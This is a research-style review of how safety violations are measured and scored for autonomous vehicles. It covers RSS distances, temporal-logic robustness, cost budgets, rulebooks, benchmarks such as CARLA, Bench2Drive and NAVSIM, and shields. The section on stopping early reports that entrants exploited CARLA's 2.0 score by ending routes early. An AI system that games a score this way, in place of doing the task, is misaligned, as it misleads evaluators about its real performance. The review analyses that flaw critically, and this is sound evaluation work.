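| Smallest gap the driver accepts | 0.5 m | 3 m |
| Time gap the driver wants | 0.1 s | 2 s |
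| Running time | 12,000 s | 12,000 s |
| Collisions and broken traffic rules | 0 | 0 |
| Time in an unsafe state | 111.64 s | 96.4 s |

The two drivers would look equally safe by collision count, but by MPrISM's measure the aggressive one is in danger for 16% longer. That difference is still small, given that the target gap to the next car is a tenth of a second for the aggressive driver and two seconds for the other. Weng and colleagues give only one total for each driver, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

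MPrISM may also be too lenient towards tailgating, because it assumes that the ego vehicle responds almost at once and in the best possible way. In another test, the ego vehicle had four cars close around it. When all five drove in the same direction at 25 m/s, MPrISM counted the ego vehicle as safe in every position tested. The method can show that an escape was physically possible, but a real driver or a slower computer might not have managed it.

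### The distance a careful driver keeps

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, does allow for a slow response. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into distances and required reactions. For two cars driving in the same direction, *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the safe distance as:

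safe distance = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear driver's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a before it responds, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car may brake at up to B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². In the worst case, the following happens:

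- During the response time the rear car covers 20 m at its original speed and another 1 m because it is accelerating. It is then travelling at 22 m/s.
- It brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop.
- The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops within 20²/16 = 25 m.

The rear car therefore needs a gap of 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, or about 2.8 seconds of driving.

Most drivers keep less distance than that in dense traffic, as do the background cars in many simulations. With the settings given earlier for the Intelligent Driver Model, a simulated driver at 20 m/s settles about 25 m behind the car in front. By the RSS formula, almost every such car would be too close. But if the rear car is also assumed to brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls from 56.5 m to 26.3 m, so a researcher can greatly reduce the number of violations by changing a single parameter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues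 do not fix the parameter values and want regulators to help set them.

A short gap is not in itself a violation in RSS. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), which applies the model in simulated tests, calls a situation longitudinally dangerous when the gap is below the safe distance. The model also sets a minimum sideways distance, since otherwise every car in the next lane would count as a danger. Cars in a dangerous situation must make the *proper response*. A car that is too close to the one in front must brake at b or harder once the response time is over.

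Researchers use this distinction to assign fault. *Efficient statistical validation* explains that the party that did not make the proper response is responsible for a crash. If two cars approach each other in the same lane, both are responsible for avoiding the collision, according to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS. Each car needs enough road to respond and stop, which is 81.5 m with the values above, or 163 m for both.

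If every driver follows the RSS rules, and the assumed response times and braking hold, no collision can occur. The braking assumption is demanding, because a car may be unable to brake at 4 m/s² on an icy road. RSS also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so a gap of 56 m and a gap of 6 m both count as too short. Weng and colleagues criticise it for not measuring safety continuously.

### Rules about a whole run

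Many driving rules concern a stretch of time. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) uses an "always" formula to define a vehicle's safe state. The formula requires that, at every moment of the period, if the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, it is not responsible for any collision that follows.

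Such a formula is either true or false for a given run. Its *robustness value* also measures how far the run is from the boundary between satisfying and breaking the rule. Suppose the rule is "the gap is always at least 5 m" and the simulator records gaps of 12, 7, 5.5 and 9 m. Subtracting 5 from each gives margins of 7, 2, 0.5 and 4 m. Because the rule must hold throughout the run, the robustness is the smallest margin, +0.5. If the smallest gap were 4.2 m, the robustness would be −0.8, and the negative value would mean that the agent broke the rule.

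For a rule with "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin over time, because the condition only has to hold once. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", the robustness is the smaller of their two margins, and with "or" it is the larger.

A tester can use these values to search for failures. A run with a robustness of +0.5 is a more promising starting point than one with +7, although neither contains a violation.

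However, the robustness of an "always" rule doesn't measure how long or how often an agent broke it. A car whose gap falls to 4.2 m for a tenth of a second gets −0.8, and so does a car that follows at 4.2 m for ten minutes. Combined rules can also mix units. Suppose the rule is "the gap is at least 5 m and the speed is at most 15 m/s", and the smallest margins are 0.5 m and 0.3 m/s. The robustness is then 0.3, the speed margin. If the researcher measures speed in km/h instead, the speed margin becomes 1.08, and the robustness is 0.5, the gap margin. The sign stays the same, but a ranking of runs may change. Researchers therefore need to put the margins on a common scale before combining them, which means deciding how many metres of gap count as much as one km/h of speed.

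### A budget for violations

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, a learning agent has to maximise its expected discounted reward while keeping its expected discounted cost within a budget. If cₜ is the cost at time step t, γ is the discount factor and d is the budget, the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … must be at most d.

The cost need not stand for a crash. It can also be the number of seconds below a safe distance, for example.

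The budget limits only the average over all runs. If a crash has a cost of 1, later costs are not discounted and the budget is 0.01, a policy can crash in 100 of 10,000 merges and still satisfy the constraint. Those crashes may all happen in the same conditions. Suppose 90% of merges take place in light traffic, where the policy never crashes, and 10% in dense traffic, where it crashes one time in ten. The average is still 0.01, so the policy is within its budget, but someone who merges only in dense traffic faces ten times the intended risk.

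Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, a crash 20 seconds into the run counts as only 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13. If all crashes happened at that point, the policy could crash in about 7.5% of runs without exceeding a limit of 0.01. This makes little sense for safety, because a later crash does no less harm.

A researcher can tighten the constraint by setting a separate budget for each kind of traffic, or by limiting the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. A budget of zero would in theory rule out crashes, but no finite test could confirm that a policy meets it, since n runs without a crash only show that the crash rate is probably below 3/n.

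Training doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its budget either. A common method multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward, raising the weight whenever the average cost is over the budget. Early in training, the weight may still be too low. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, warn that constraints of this type can permit violations at that stage and when traffic differs from that in training.

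### When constraints conflict

Sometimes an agent can't satisfy every constraint. Suppose a parked van takes up half the lane, its driver is standing beside it, and a solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. The ego vehicle can stay in its lane and pass 0.3 m from the van driver, cross the solid line and pass 1.5 m away, or wait. A simple count gives each choice one violation, because staying in the lane breaks the clearance rule, crossing the line breaks the rule about staying in lane, and waiting breaks the rule about reaching the destination.

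*Rulebooks* deal with such cases by ranking the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced them for the cars of the self-driving company nuTonomy. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines a rulebook as a finite set of rules with a pre-order, so one of two rules may have priority over the other, the two may rank equally, or they may be unranked relative to each other. The program evaluates each rule over the vehicle's whole trajectory and uses the priorities to compare trajectories.

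In the example, suppose clearance ranks first, staying in lane second and reaching the destination last. Squeezing past is the worst choice because it breaks the most important rule. Crossing the line is the second worst, so the ego vehicle waits until the van leaves. If the researcher instead ranks reaching the destination above staying in lane, the ego vehicle crosses the line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification* suggests that national regulation should ideally set the order of the rules, following public debate.

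Strict priorities can also produce odd results. If more clearance is always better and always comes first, one extra centimetre justifies driving a hundred metres on the wrong side of the road. A threshold such as "at least 1 m" avoids this, because clearance beyond it brings no benefit. If a rulebook leaves the speed limit and the lane rule unranked, and one trajectory breaks only the first while another breaks only the second, the rulebook does not determine which is better.

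A safety study should report violations separately for each rule, rather than only as a total, and note whether the agent had an option that broke only less important rules. Crossing a solid line to protect a pedestrian is a better choice than crossing it to save time, but both add one to the total.

### What to divide by

Researchers usually report violations as a rate. Wang and colleagues calculate two rates for the same events. The rate per agent is the share of moving agents involved in at least one event, and the rate per scene is the share of scenes with at least one event. In a test of one scene with 20 moving vehicles, a collision between two of them gives a rate of 10% per agent and 100% per scene.

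Wang and colleagues used these rates to compare learned models of background drivers, including GUMP, SMART and CAT-K. They also tested CRAFT, their own addition to such models, which makes abnormal actions less likely.

| | Collisions, per agent | Collisions, per scene | Off the road, per agent | Off the road, per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 0.56% | 5.2% | 1.59% | 14.4% |
| GUMP | 4.06% | 36.3% | 3.80% | 26.9% |
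| SMART | 3.13% | 15.1% | 2.52% | 19.1% |
| SMART with CRAFT | 2.60% | 11.9% | 2.06% | 17.1% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 2.46% | 10.8% | 2.26% | 16.6% |

GUMP's collision rate is 30% higher than SMART's when counted per agent and 2.4 times as high when counted per scene, which suggests that SMART's collisions cluster in fewer scenes. The choice of count also changes the ranking for leaving the road, where CRAFT has a lower rate with SMART than with CAT-K per agent but a higher one per scene.

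The rate per scene also depends on the number of agents in the scene. If each agent independently has a 0.5% chance of a violation, about 5% of scenes with 10 agents will contain at least one violation, compared with 22% of scenes with 50 agents. A rate per scene from a quiet suburb therefore can't be compared directly with one from a city centre.

For traffic signals, Wang and colleagues report only the rate per scene. They argue that most agents in a scene are not facing a traffic light at any given time, so including them all would make the rate look very low, and that one car running a red light can disrupt the whole junction. The first argument is sound, but it also supports dividing by the number of vehicles that reach a red light. This rate would show how often agents disobey a signal when they have the chance, and it would not grow with the size of the scene.

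These choices can greatly change the measured violation rate. CAT-K has a traffic-violation rate of 3.5% under the challenge's own scoring software, which divides by agents, and 36.5% under Wang and colleagues' method, which divides by scenes and also counts vehicles that remain stopped at a green light. Because their method differs in both ways, the two figures don't show how much each change contributes.

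Geng and colleagues report the share of time steps with a violation and also define the share of trajectories without one. Neither number determines the other. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of steps over 100 trajectories of 100 steps each. The share of trajectories without a violation is 99% if all the violations fall in one trajectory, but zero if each trajectory contains one. The rate per step suits constraints where duration matters, such as following too closely. It makes little sense for collisions, because a run that ends at impact has at most one collision step, so the rate for a collision falls as the run gets longer.

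Distance is the usual denominator for real cars, and it too can change a comparison. Weng and colleagues' aggressive driver spent 16% more time in an unsafe state than the other driver over the same number of hours, but it covered only 151.38 km, compared with the other's 161.6 km. Per kilometre, it spent 0.74 s in an unsafe state, 24% more than the other driver's 0.60 s. The rate per kilometre is more relevant to a passenger who has to get from one place to another. For a merge, the rate per attempt is better still, since the danger hardly depends on how far the car drove before reaching the ramp.

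### During training and afterwards

A learning agent commits some violations only because it tries random actions during training. Researchers therefore need to count training violations separately from those in a later test, when the agent no longer learns or acts at random.

Yan and colleagues did this for highway driving in the CARLA simulator. They compared their own method, which restricts the agent to actions that keep a safe distance, with several others. These included plain reinforcement learning with a penalty for collisions and the weighted-cost method for keeping to a budget. The "forced lane changes" in the last row are sudden moves by neighbouring cars into the ego vehicle's lane.

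| Method and task | Training runs without a collision | Test runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning, merging | 0% | 97.3% |
| Budget with a weighted cost, merging | 84.6% | 57.1% |
| Yan and colleagues' method, merging | 100% | 100% |
| Yan and colleagues' method, two lanes with forced lane changes | 100% | 92.9% |

For merging, plain reinforcement learning has the worst record of the three methods in training but nearly the best in the test. Its training figure is surprisingly low, because a policy that avoids collisions in 97.3% of test merges might be expected to avoid them at least occasionally while learning. The test figure makes the policy look better than it is, because the policy completed only 59.3% of its merges. The budget method, by contrast, crashed more often after training than during it.

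Which column matters more depends on where the agent learns. If it learns only in simulation, the crashes in training harm nobody, and only the test shows how the finished policy behaves. If it continues learning on a real road, every violation in training is real. The total number of violations then matters as well as the rate, because an agent that needs twice as many runs to learn will cause twice as many crashes at the same rate.

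An agent that has no collisions in training can still crash in testing. Yan and colleagues' trained agent had no collisions in their tests in ordinary traffic, but with forced lane changes it crashed in 7.1% of runs on two lanes and 13.4% on a multi-lane road. Their conclusion that the method stays collision-free in both training and testing therefore holds only for the tests in ordinary traffic.

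## How do benchmarks turn violations into a score?

Separate violation rates often don't show which of two driving systems is better, because one may hit fewer cars while the other runs fewer red lights. Public benchmarks need a ranking, so their organisers combine violations and progress into one number, which means deciding how many red-light violations count as much as a collision. The formula also affects how entrants drive. In one competition, they could score higher by stopping before the end of the route.

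### The CARLA Leaderboard

The CARLA Leaderboard is an open competition for driving software in the CARLA simulator. The ego vehicle must follow a set route through traffic, coping with merges, pedestrians and emergency vehicles. Its driving score for a route is the percentage of the distance it completes multiplied by an infraction factor. Its final score is the average over all routes.

The infraction factor starts at 1. In version 2.0, every violation multiplied it by a coefficient. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* lists coefficients of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. With these coefficients, hitting a pedestrian lowers the score about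 as much as running two red lights, since 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49.

Scores under version 2.0 were very low, with a maximum of 6.8 out of 100 according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). The length of the routes explains much of this. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) count around 100 traffic scenarios on each of the public routes, which average 8.67 km in one simulated town and 12.39 km in another. If a car handles 95 of 100 scenarios perfectly but hits a vehicle in each of the other five, its score is 100 × 0.60⁵ = 7.8.

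Zimmerlin and colleagues also tested a basic version of their system on short routes with one scenario each, where it completed 99% of the distance with an average infraction factor of 0.86. If every scenario on a long route multiplied the factor by 0.86, a car that drove through all 100 would score almost zero. If it stopped after seven scenarios, it would get the best possible score, 7 × 0.86⁷ = 2.4. On the Leaderboard's secret test routes, their final system completed 11.8% of the distance and scored 5.6, the second-best result in their comparison. The car may have completed so little because it got stuck, not because it stopped on purpose.

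### Stopping early

When CARLA announced version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, it said that participants had learned to exploit the score. They ended the simulation after a certain percentage of the route because driving on risked higher penalties than staying still. CARLA objected that teams were looking for the best moment to stop rather than improving their driving software. An agent can end a route by doing nothing for 180 seconds, and it keeps the score it has reached.

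When a benchmark multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.60 for each vehicle hit, a car can score higher by stopping early than by finishing. A car that hits one vehicle in each quarter of the route scores 50 × 0.60² = 18 if it stops halfway and 100 × 0.60⁴ ≈ 13 if it finishes.

The new version replaces the repeated multiplication with a sum:

infraction factor = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of violations)

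A higher coefficient now means a more serious violation. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets it at 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The first violation lowers the score by almost the same amount as before. One vehicle collision gives a factor of 1/(1 + 0.70) = 0.59 instead of 0.60. Later violations lower it much less than before, so the car in the example now scores highest by finishing.

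| Car stops after | Vehicle collisions so far | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the route | 1 | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 3 | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 4 | 13.0 | 26.3 |

Under version 2.1, driving further always raises the score if violations come at a steady rate. Doubling the distance doubles the percentage completed but less than doubles the denominator, because the 1 in the denominator stays the same.

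This no longer holds if the violations cluster late in the route. A car that hits one vehicle in the first half and three in the second scores 50/1.7 = 29.4 if it stops halfway and 100/3.8 = 26.3 if it finishes. A car with no violations in the first half can lose even more by continuing, since it scores 50 if it stops halfway but 41.7 if it finishes and hits two vehicles on the way. CARLA's claim that early stopping "will no longer be valid" is therefore too strong, but the strategy is much harder to exploit than it was under version 2.0. A team then only needed to know its average violation rate, whereas now it has to know that the worst part of a secret route is still ahead.

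A drawback of the change is that a team whose system drives badly now gains less from preventing one more serious collision. Under version 2.0, hitting a pedestrian halved any car's score. Under version 2.1, it still lowers the score of a car with a clean record from 100 to 50, but it lowers the score of a car that has already hit four vehicles only from 26.3 to 20.8.

### Short routes and slow driving

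*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) kept the multiplication but shortened the routes, partly to make scores less erratic. On a long route, a car that covers 90% of the distance scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two, although the driving may hardly differ. The benchmark also runs in CARLA and has 44 kinds of scenario, with five routes for each. Each of the 220 routes is about 150 m long and contains a single scenario, so a car has little opportunity to accumulate violations.

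Bench2Drive reports the average driving score and a success rate, which is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any violation. A driving score in the sixties can come from very poor driving, since a car that finishes every route but hits one vehicle on each has a driving score of 60 and a success rate of zero. The success rate, however, doesn't reflect how serious a violation is, because a route fails whether the car misses a stop sign or injures a pedestrian.

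Which system leads also depends on the measure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch, 2026) collects published results for 15 systems. SparseDriveV2 has the highest driving score, 89.15, but it succeeds on 70.0% of routes, while DiffRefiner scores 87.10 and succeeds on 71.4%. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 72.7% for its own system, BevAD. All three systems fail on more than a quarter of the routes.

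Comparing such results requires knowing how each study treated slow driving. Bench2Drive at first followed CARLA, which compares the ego vehicle's speed with that of nearby traffic and lowers the driving score if the car is too slow. In August 2024 the developers removed this penalty from the driving score, doubled the limit on running time and added separate measures of efficiency and smoothness, according to the project's update notes (Bench2Drive, 2024). Some researchers still use the older method. Wang and colleagues give the example of Hydra-NeXt, which scores 65.89 with the speed penalty and 73.86 under the newer rules.

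There are good arguments both for including a speed penalty in the driving score and for reporting efficiency separately. Jia and colleagues found that the score's heavy penalties for violations encourage overly cautious driving, which a speed penalty counteracts. But with a speed penalty, a low score may result from either collisions or hesitation. Under the newer rules, the driving score is easier to interpret as a measure of violations, but a very slow car loses no points as long as it finishes in time, so the efficiency figure has to be reported alongside the score.

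### Scores with gates

NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recordings of real traffic, uses a score in which one serious violation can cancel the credit for everything else. The driving software receives camera images from a recorded scene, plus laser scans if it uses them, and plans a path for the next four seconds. NAVSIM then moves the ego vehicle along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The test is open-loop, but it checks the path for collisions and other faults instead of measuring its distance from the human driver's path.

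Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the score as:

score = collision × road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

| Subscore | Possible values | How the car loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1, 0.5 or 0 | 0.5 for one at-fault collision with a static object such as a traffic cone, 0 for anything worse |
| Road | 1 or 0 | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area |
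| Time to collision | 1 or 0 | 0 if it falls to 0.9 s or less |
| Progress | 0 to 1 | distance along the route as a share of an estimated safe maximum |
| Comfort | 1 or 0 | 0 if acceleration, jerk or a similar quantity exceeds its limit |

If either of the first two subscores is zero, the whole score is zero. Dauner and colleagues write that the formula closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score. The formula comes from PDM-Closed, a planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition and used such a score to choose among candidate paths.

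Because the recorded road users cannot react, the collision gate counts only at-fault collisions, so a planner is not penalized when a replayed car hits the ego vehicle from behind. The ego vehicle counts as at fault if it hits something stationary, if it hits anything with its front, or if it has a side collision while in a junction or across several lanes.

A car that makes 80% of the possible progress without any fault scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12 = 0.92. Hitting a traffic cone halves the score, and hitting a pedestrian reduces it to zero. A car that never moves gets no points for progress but keeps the others, so it scores 7/12 = 0.58, whereas it would score zero on the CARLA Leaderboard.

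The gates prevent a planner from making up for a collision with faster progress in the same scene, but not in other scenes, because the final result is an average over all scenes. If the planner above raised its progress from 80% to 90% by driving faster everywhere, its score would rise to 0.96 in each scene without a fault. It could then cause a serious collision in 4% of scenes and still have a slightly higher average than before.

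The scores also depend heavily on which scenes the organisers include. In the unfiltered recordings, a car that keeps its speed and drives straight scores 78.7 out of 100, compared with 90.9 for the human drivers. Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which this simple car scored above 80, since those required no real decision, and scenes in which the human scored below 80, often because of labelling errors. In the resulting training set, the simple car scores 22.4 and the human 94.9. The filtering makes the test much harder, but it also guarantees the human driver a high score.

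The original score ignores red lights because the traffic-light data often wrongly showed the human driver running them. A later version adds gates for red lights and driving in the wrong direction. According to Wang and colleagues, this version does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. This prevents many false penalties caused by labelling errors, but it also means that a planner is not penalised for copying a real human violation.

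### Do NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop results?

NAVSIM tests take little compute and give the same result every time, while a closed-loop test in CARLA can take hours and varies from run to run. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether systems that do well in NAVSIM also do well in the CARLA-based Bench2Drive. They collected existing results for 15 systems and compared the two benchmarks' rankings of the eight that had complete results on both.

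They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, they examined seven systems for which another study had measured the distance between the planned path and the human driver's.

| Open-loop measure | Systems | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.36 |
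| NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress subscore | 8 | 0.83 |
| Road subscore | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time-to-collision subscore | 8 | 0.59 |
| Collision subscore | 8 | 0.45 |

The negative sign in the first row is expected, since a smaller distance is better, but a correlation this weak among seven systems could easily be chance. Holtz and colleagues found a similar gap within a single system. When they compressed the information that reached BevAD's planner, its driving score in Bench2Drive rose from 66.86 to 82.62, while its open-loop path error fell only from 1.45 m to 1.43 m.

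The NAVSIM score predicts closed-loop performance far better than distance does. The collision subscore has a correlation of only 0.45, but that does not show that avoiding collisions matters little in closed-loop driving. Seven of the eight systems have collision subscores between 97.8 and 98.6, so tiny differences determine most of their ranking. Without the eighth, SafeDrive, which scores 99.5, the correlation rises to about 0.67.

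SafeDrive is the clearest exception in the study. It ranks third of the eight systems in NAVSIM and fifth in Bench2Drive. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a NAVSIM score of 91.6, with 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes. In Bench2Drive, the system has a driving score of 66.77 and succeeds on 42.4% of routes.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, saying that SafeDrive loses points for driving too slowly and for running out of time. This explanation doesn't fit their data well. They state that these comparisons use Bench2Drive's newer rules, under which slow driving no longer lowers the driving score. SafeDrive also has the third-highest progress subscore, 84.3, ahead of VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both have better driving scores. Timeouts may still have contributed, but the study has no breakdown of SafeDrive's failures that would show this.

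Another possible reason is that the two benchmarks tested different trained networks. Kim and colleagues trained SafeDrive separately for each, with three cameras for NAVSIM and four for Bench2Drive. The correlation is therefore some evidence about designs, but little evidence about whether a particular trained system will drive safely. The eight designs also differ in their sensors, training data and neural networks, any of which could affect both results.

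The data also cover too few systems to show which parts of the NAVSIM score matter. Wang and colleagues found the same correlation of 0.90 when they multiplied only the collision, road and progress subscores, and again when they multiplied only the road and progress subscores. They caution that time to collision may become more informative once systems differ more in it. They also note that a single system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and that most published results come from a single run. SafeDrive scores about 7 points below the system ranked just above it, so noise could partly explain its low rank.

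A developer can reasonably use NAVSIM to decide which designs to put through a resource-intensive closed-loop test. A high NAVSIM score cannot replace that test, and SafeDrive shows how far a design's closed-loop results can fall short of its NAVSIM score.

### One number or several?

A single number gives a competition a winner and developers a clear target. It also stops entrants from choosing whichever measure makes them look best. A car that never moves causes no collisions and runs no red lights, so only a score that includes progress ranks it last. Even when benchmarks report separate rates, anyone choosing between a system that hits fewer vehicles and one that runs fewer red lights must decide which matters more. A published formula at least lets others criticize that decision.

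However, the same score can describe very different driving. Under version 2.1 of the CARLA Leaderboard, these three cars all score 50:

- One finishes the route and hits a pedestrian.
- One finishes the route and runs four stop signs.
- One stops halfway without any violation.

The driving score depends on the length of the route. Under version 2.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard, a car that hits a vehicle every 5 km scores 60 on a 5 km route and 36 on a 10 km route, although it drives equally well on both. *PRIBOOT* (2024) criticises this bias against long routes and adds a score based on the rate of infractions.

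A single target also gives developers a reason to build their systems around it. SafeDrive predicts all five NAVSIM subscores for its candidate paths and uses them to choose one. This is a sensible way to avoid collisions, but the benchmark then partly measures how well the system has learned the benchmark's rules. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) also trains its planner to predict such scores, but keeps the safety and efficiency scores separate so that the driving behaviour can be adjusted.

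Publishing both the total and its parts takes little extra work. Wang and colleagues recommend that leaderboards display the subscores prominently, and CARLA already reports each type of infraction per kilometre. Those rates should be read alongside the completion figure because they cover only the distance the car drove, so a car that stops before the hardest junction has no violations there.

The total score can hide what a safety mechanism changed. For example, a car might finish its route but hit two vehicles on the way. With the mechanism, it hits only one but gets stuck after 70% of the route. Its score under version 2.1 barely changes, from 100/2.4 = 41.7 to 70/1.7 = 41.2, even though the car has 29% fewer collisions per kilometre and completes 30% less of its route.

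## Do shields and other safety layers keep a simulated vehicle within its constraints?

With the best safety layers, at least 97% of trips in ordinary simulated traffic end without a collision. Several of these layers come with a proof that there should be no collisions at all. The proofs depend on assumptions about the car's brakes, the other drivers and the information the layer receives, and the vehicle can still violate its constraints where the simulation does not match those assumptions.

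Inside a vehicle, shields, action limits and control barrier functions work while the car drives, removing or replacing an action before the car carries it out. Lagrangian methods change how heavily a violation counts against the policy, and they do so only during training.

### Shields built from a model of the road

To decide which actions are safe, a shield needs a model of what can happen next. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, treats driving as a game between the ego vehicle and everyone else. In one of the tests, two cars approach a junction without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. The program computes the shield before the drive:

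1. It divides the road into steps of 2 m and speed into steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million combinations for the two cars. Every half second, each car can accelerate, coast or brake.
2. It marks the states that count as a collision.
3. It works backwards from these. A state is also lost if the other driver can force the ego vehicle into a marked state whatever the ego vehicle does. The program repeats this step until it finds no more lost states.
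4. For every remaining state, it stores the actions that keep the ego vehicle out of the lost ones.

A simpler case shows the effect of working backwards. Suppose a parked car blocks the lane and the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s. If it can brake at 2 m/s², the value in Cano Córdoba's model, it needs 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 m to stop. At 24 m it can therefore no longer stop in time, even though it has not yet hit the parked car. At 32 m the ego vehicle can safely coast for half a second, because it will then be 27 m away and still able to stop. Accelerating is unsafe, because after half a second it would be about 27 m away at 11 m/s and need 30 m to stop. At 28 m even coasting is unsafe, so it must brake.

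A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of safe actions and lets it choose among them. A *post-shield* lets the policy choose first and replaces the action if it is not on the list. In the junction test, the replacement was always the most cautious safe action.

A shield keeps the car from ever colliding if the car starts outside the lost states and the model covers everything the other driver can do. This holds whatever action the policy outputs, so a shield can protect an untrained network as well as a trained one.

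The shield's guarantee fails when its information is out of date, unless the shield allows for the delay. If a reading is half a second old, a car that appears to be 28 m from the obstacle is actually 23 m away and can no longer stop in time. The shield can correct for the ego vehicle's own movement because it stores the actions taken since the reading, but it has no such record for the other car. After 1.5 s, a car last seen at 10 m/s may have travelled anything from 12.75 to 17.25 m in this model, and the shield has to choose an action that is safe for the whole range.

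Cano Córdoba computed such shields for delays of up to 1.5 s and made CARLA's standard driver more reckless so that the shields would have to intervene. The shields prevented collisions in every scenario. However, the thesis mentions only multiple scenarios with different starting positions and speeds, not the number of runs, so the rule of three gives no upper bound on the crash rate. The computing time rose from 1.5 s without delay to 167 s with the longest delay, which is still short for a calculation done before the drive.

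Shields must be more cautious to tolerate delay. With longer delays the shields braked earlier, and they often switched on and off within a single run because the worst case they allowed for did not occur. The junction test measured when the shields acted, not how much later the car arrived. A simpler experiment in the thesis measured the loss in performance. A robot collected treasures on a grid while avoiding a child who chased it, in games of 2,000 steps. With a pre-shield, the robot collected 50.1 treasures on average without delay and 30.2 with a delay of three steps, a drop of 40%. With one type of post-shield, the average fell from 42.5 to 26.8.

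The guarantee also covers only what the specification forbids. In a second CARLA test, with pedestrians at a crossing, a state was unsafe if the car was moving faster than 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian who was nearer the crossing than the car was. A car could therefore have touched a pedestrian at walking pace without breaking this rule.

### A shield that accepts some risk

A shield that guards against everything a pedestrian could do would keep a car from moving through a busy car park. For automated valet parking, Cano Córdoba therefore built a *probabilistic shield*, which intervenes only when the risk of a collision exceeds a threshold.

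The shield uses a Markov decision process, with probabilities for where the car and a pedestrian will be after each step. The car's probabilities come from repeated trials on a detailed computer model of a real vehicle. The pedestrians' speeds follow a normal distribution, with separate values for adults, elderly people and children. When the policy proposes an action, the shield looks up the highest probability of avoiding a collision after that action. If that probability is too low, the shield changes the throttle or brake command, but never the steering.

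To keep the model small, the program runs a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian, and the car may take only actions that all the shields allow. In theory there may be no such action, for example if the car must accelerate to avoid one person and brake to avoid another. Cano Córdoba did not encounter this in tests in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator, because hard braking is usually safe at parking speeds. The tests compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake that reacts to the expected time to collision, and the aim was to intervene more gently than the brake does.

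A probabilistic shield limits the risk of each decision, but the total risk grows with the number of decisions. If a car had a 1% chance of hitting each of 100 pedestrians, and these risks were independent, it would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one.

### Limits from a formula

A safety layer can also derive its limits from a formula for stopping distance. The highway study by Yan and colleagues used a formula similar to the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If two cars travel at 25 m/s with equally good brakes, and the driver behind needs one second to react, the safe distance is 25 m.

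The program checks this kind of distance for four vehicles, those ahead of and behind the ego vehicle in its own lane and in the next lane. The results of these checks determine which of four actions the policy may use.

| Gaps that are too short | Actions allowed |
|---|---|
| None | faster, slower, keep speed, change lane |
| Ahead, same lane | slower, change lane |
| Behind, same lane | faster, keep speed, change lane |
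| Ahead and behind, same lane | change lane |
| Ahead and behind, same lane, and at least one in the next lane | keep speed |

If the first network proposes a forbidden action, the program switches to a second network trained without that action, and then to a third trained without two of the actions.

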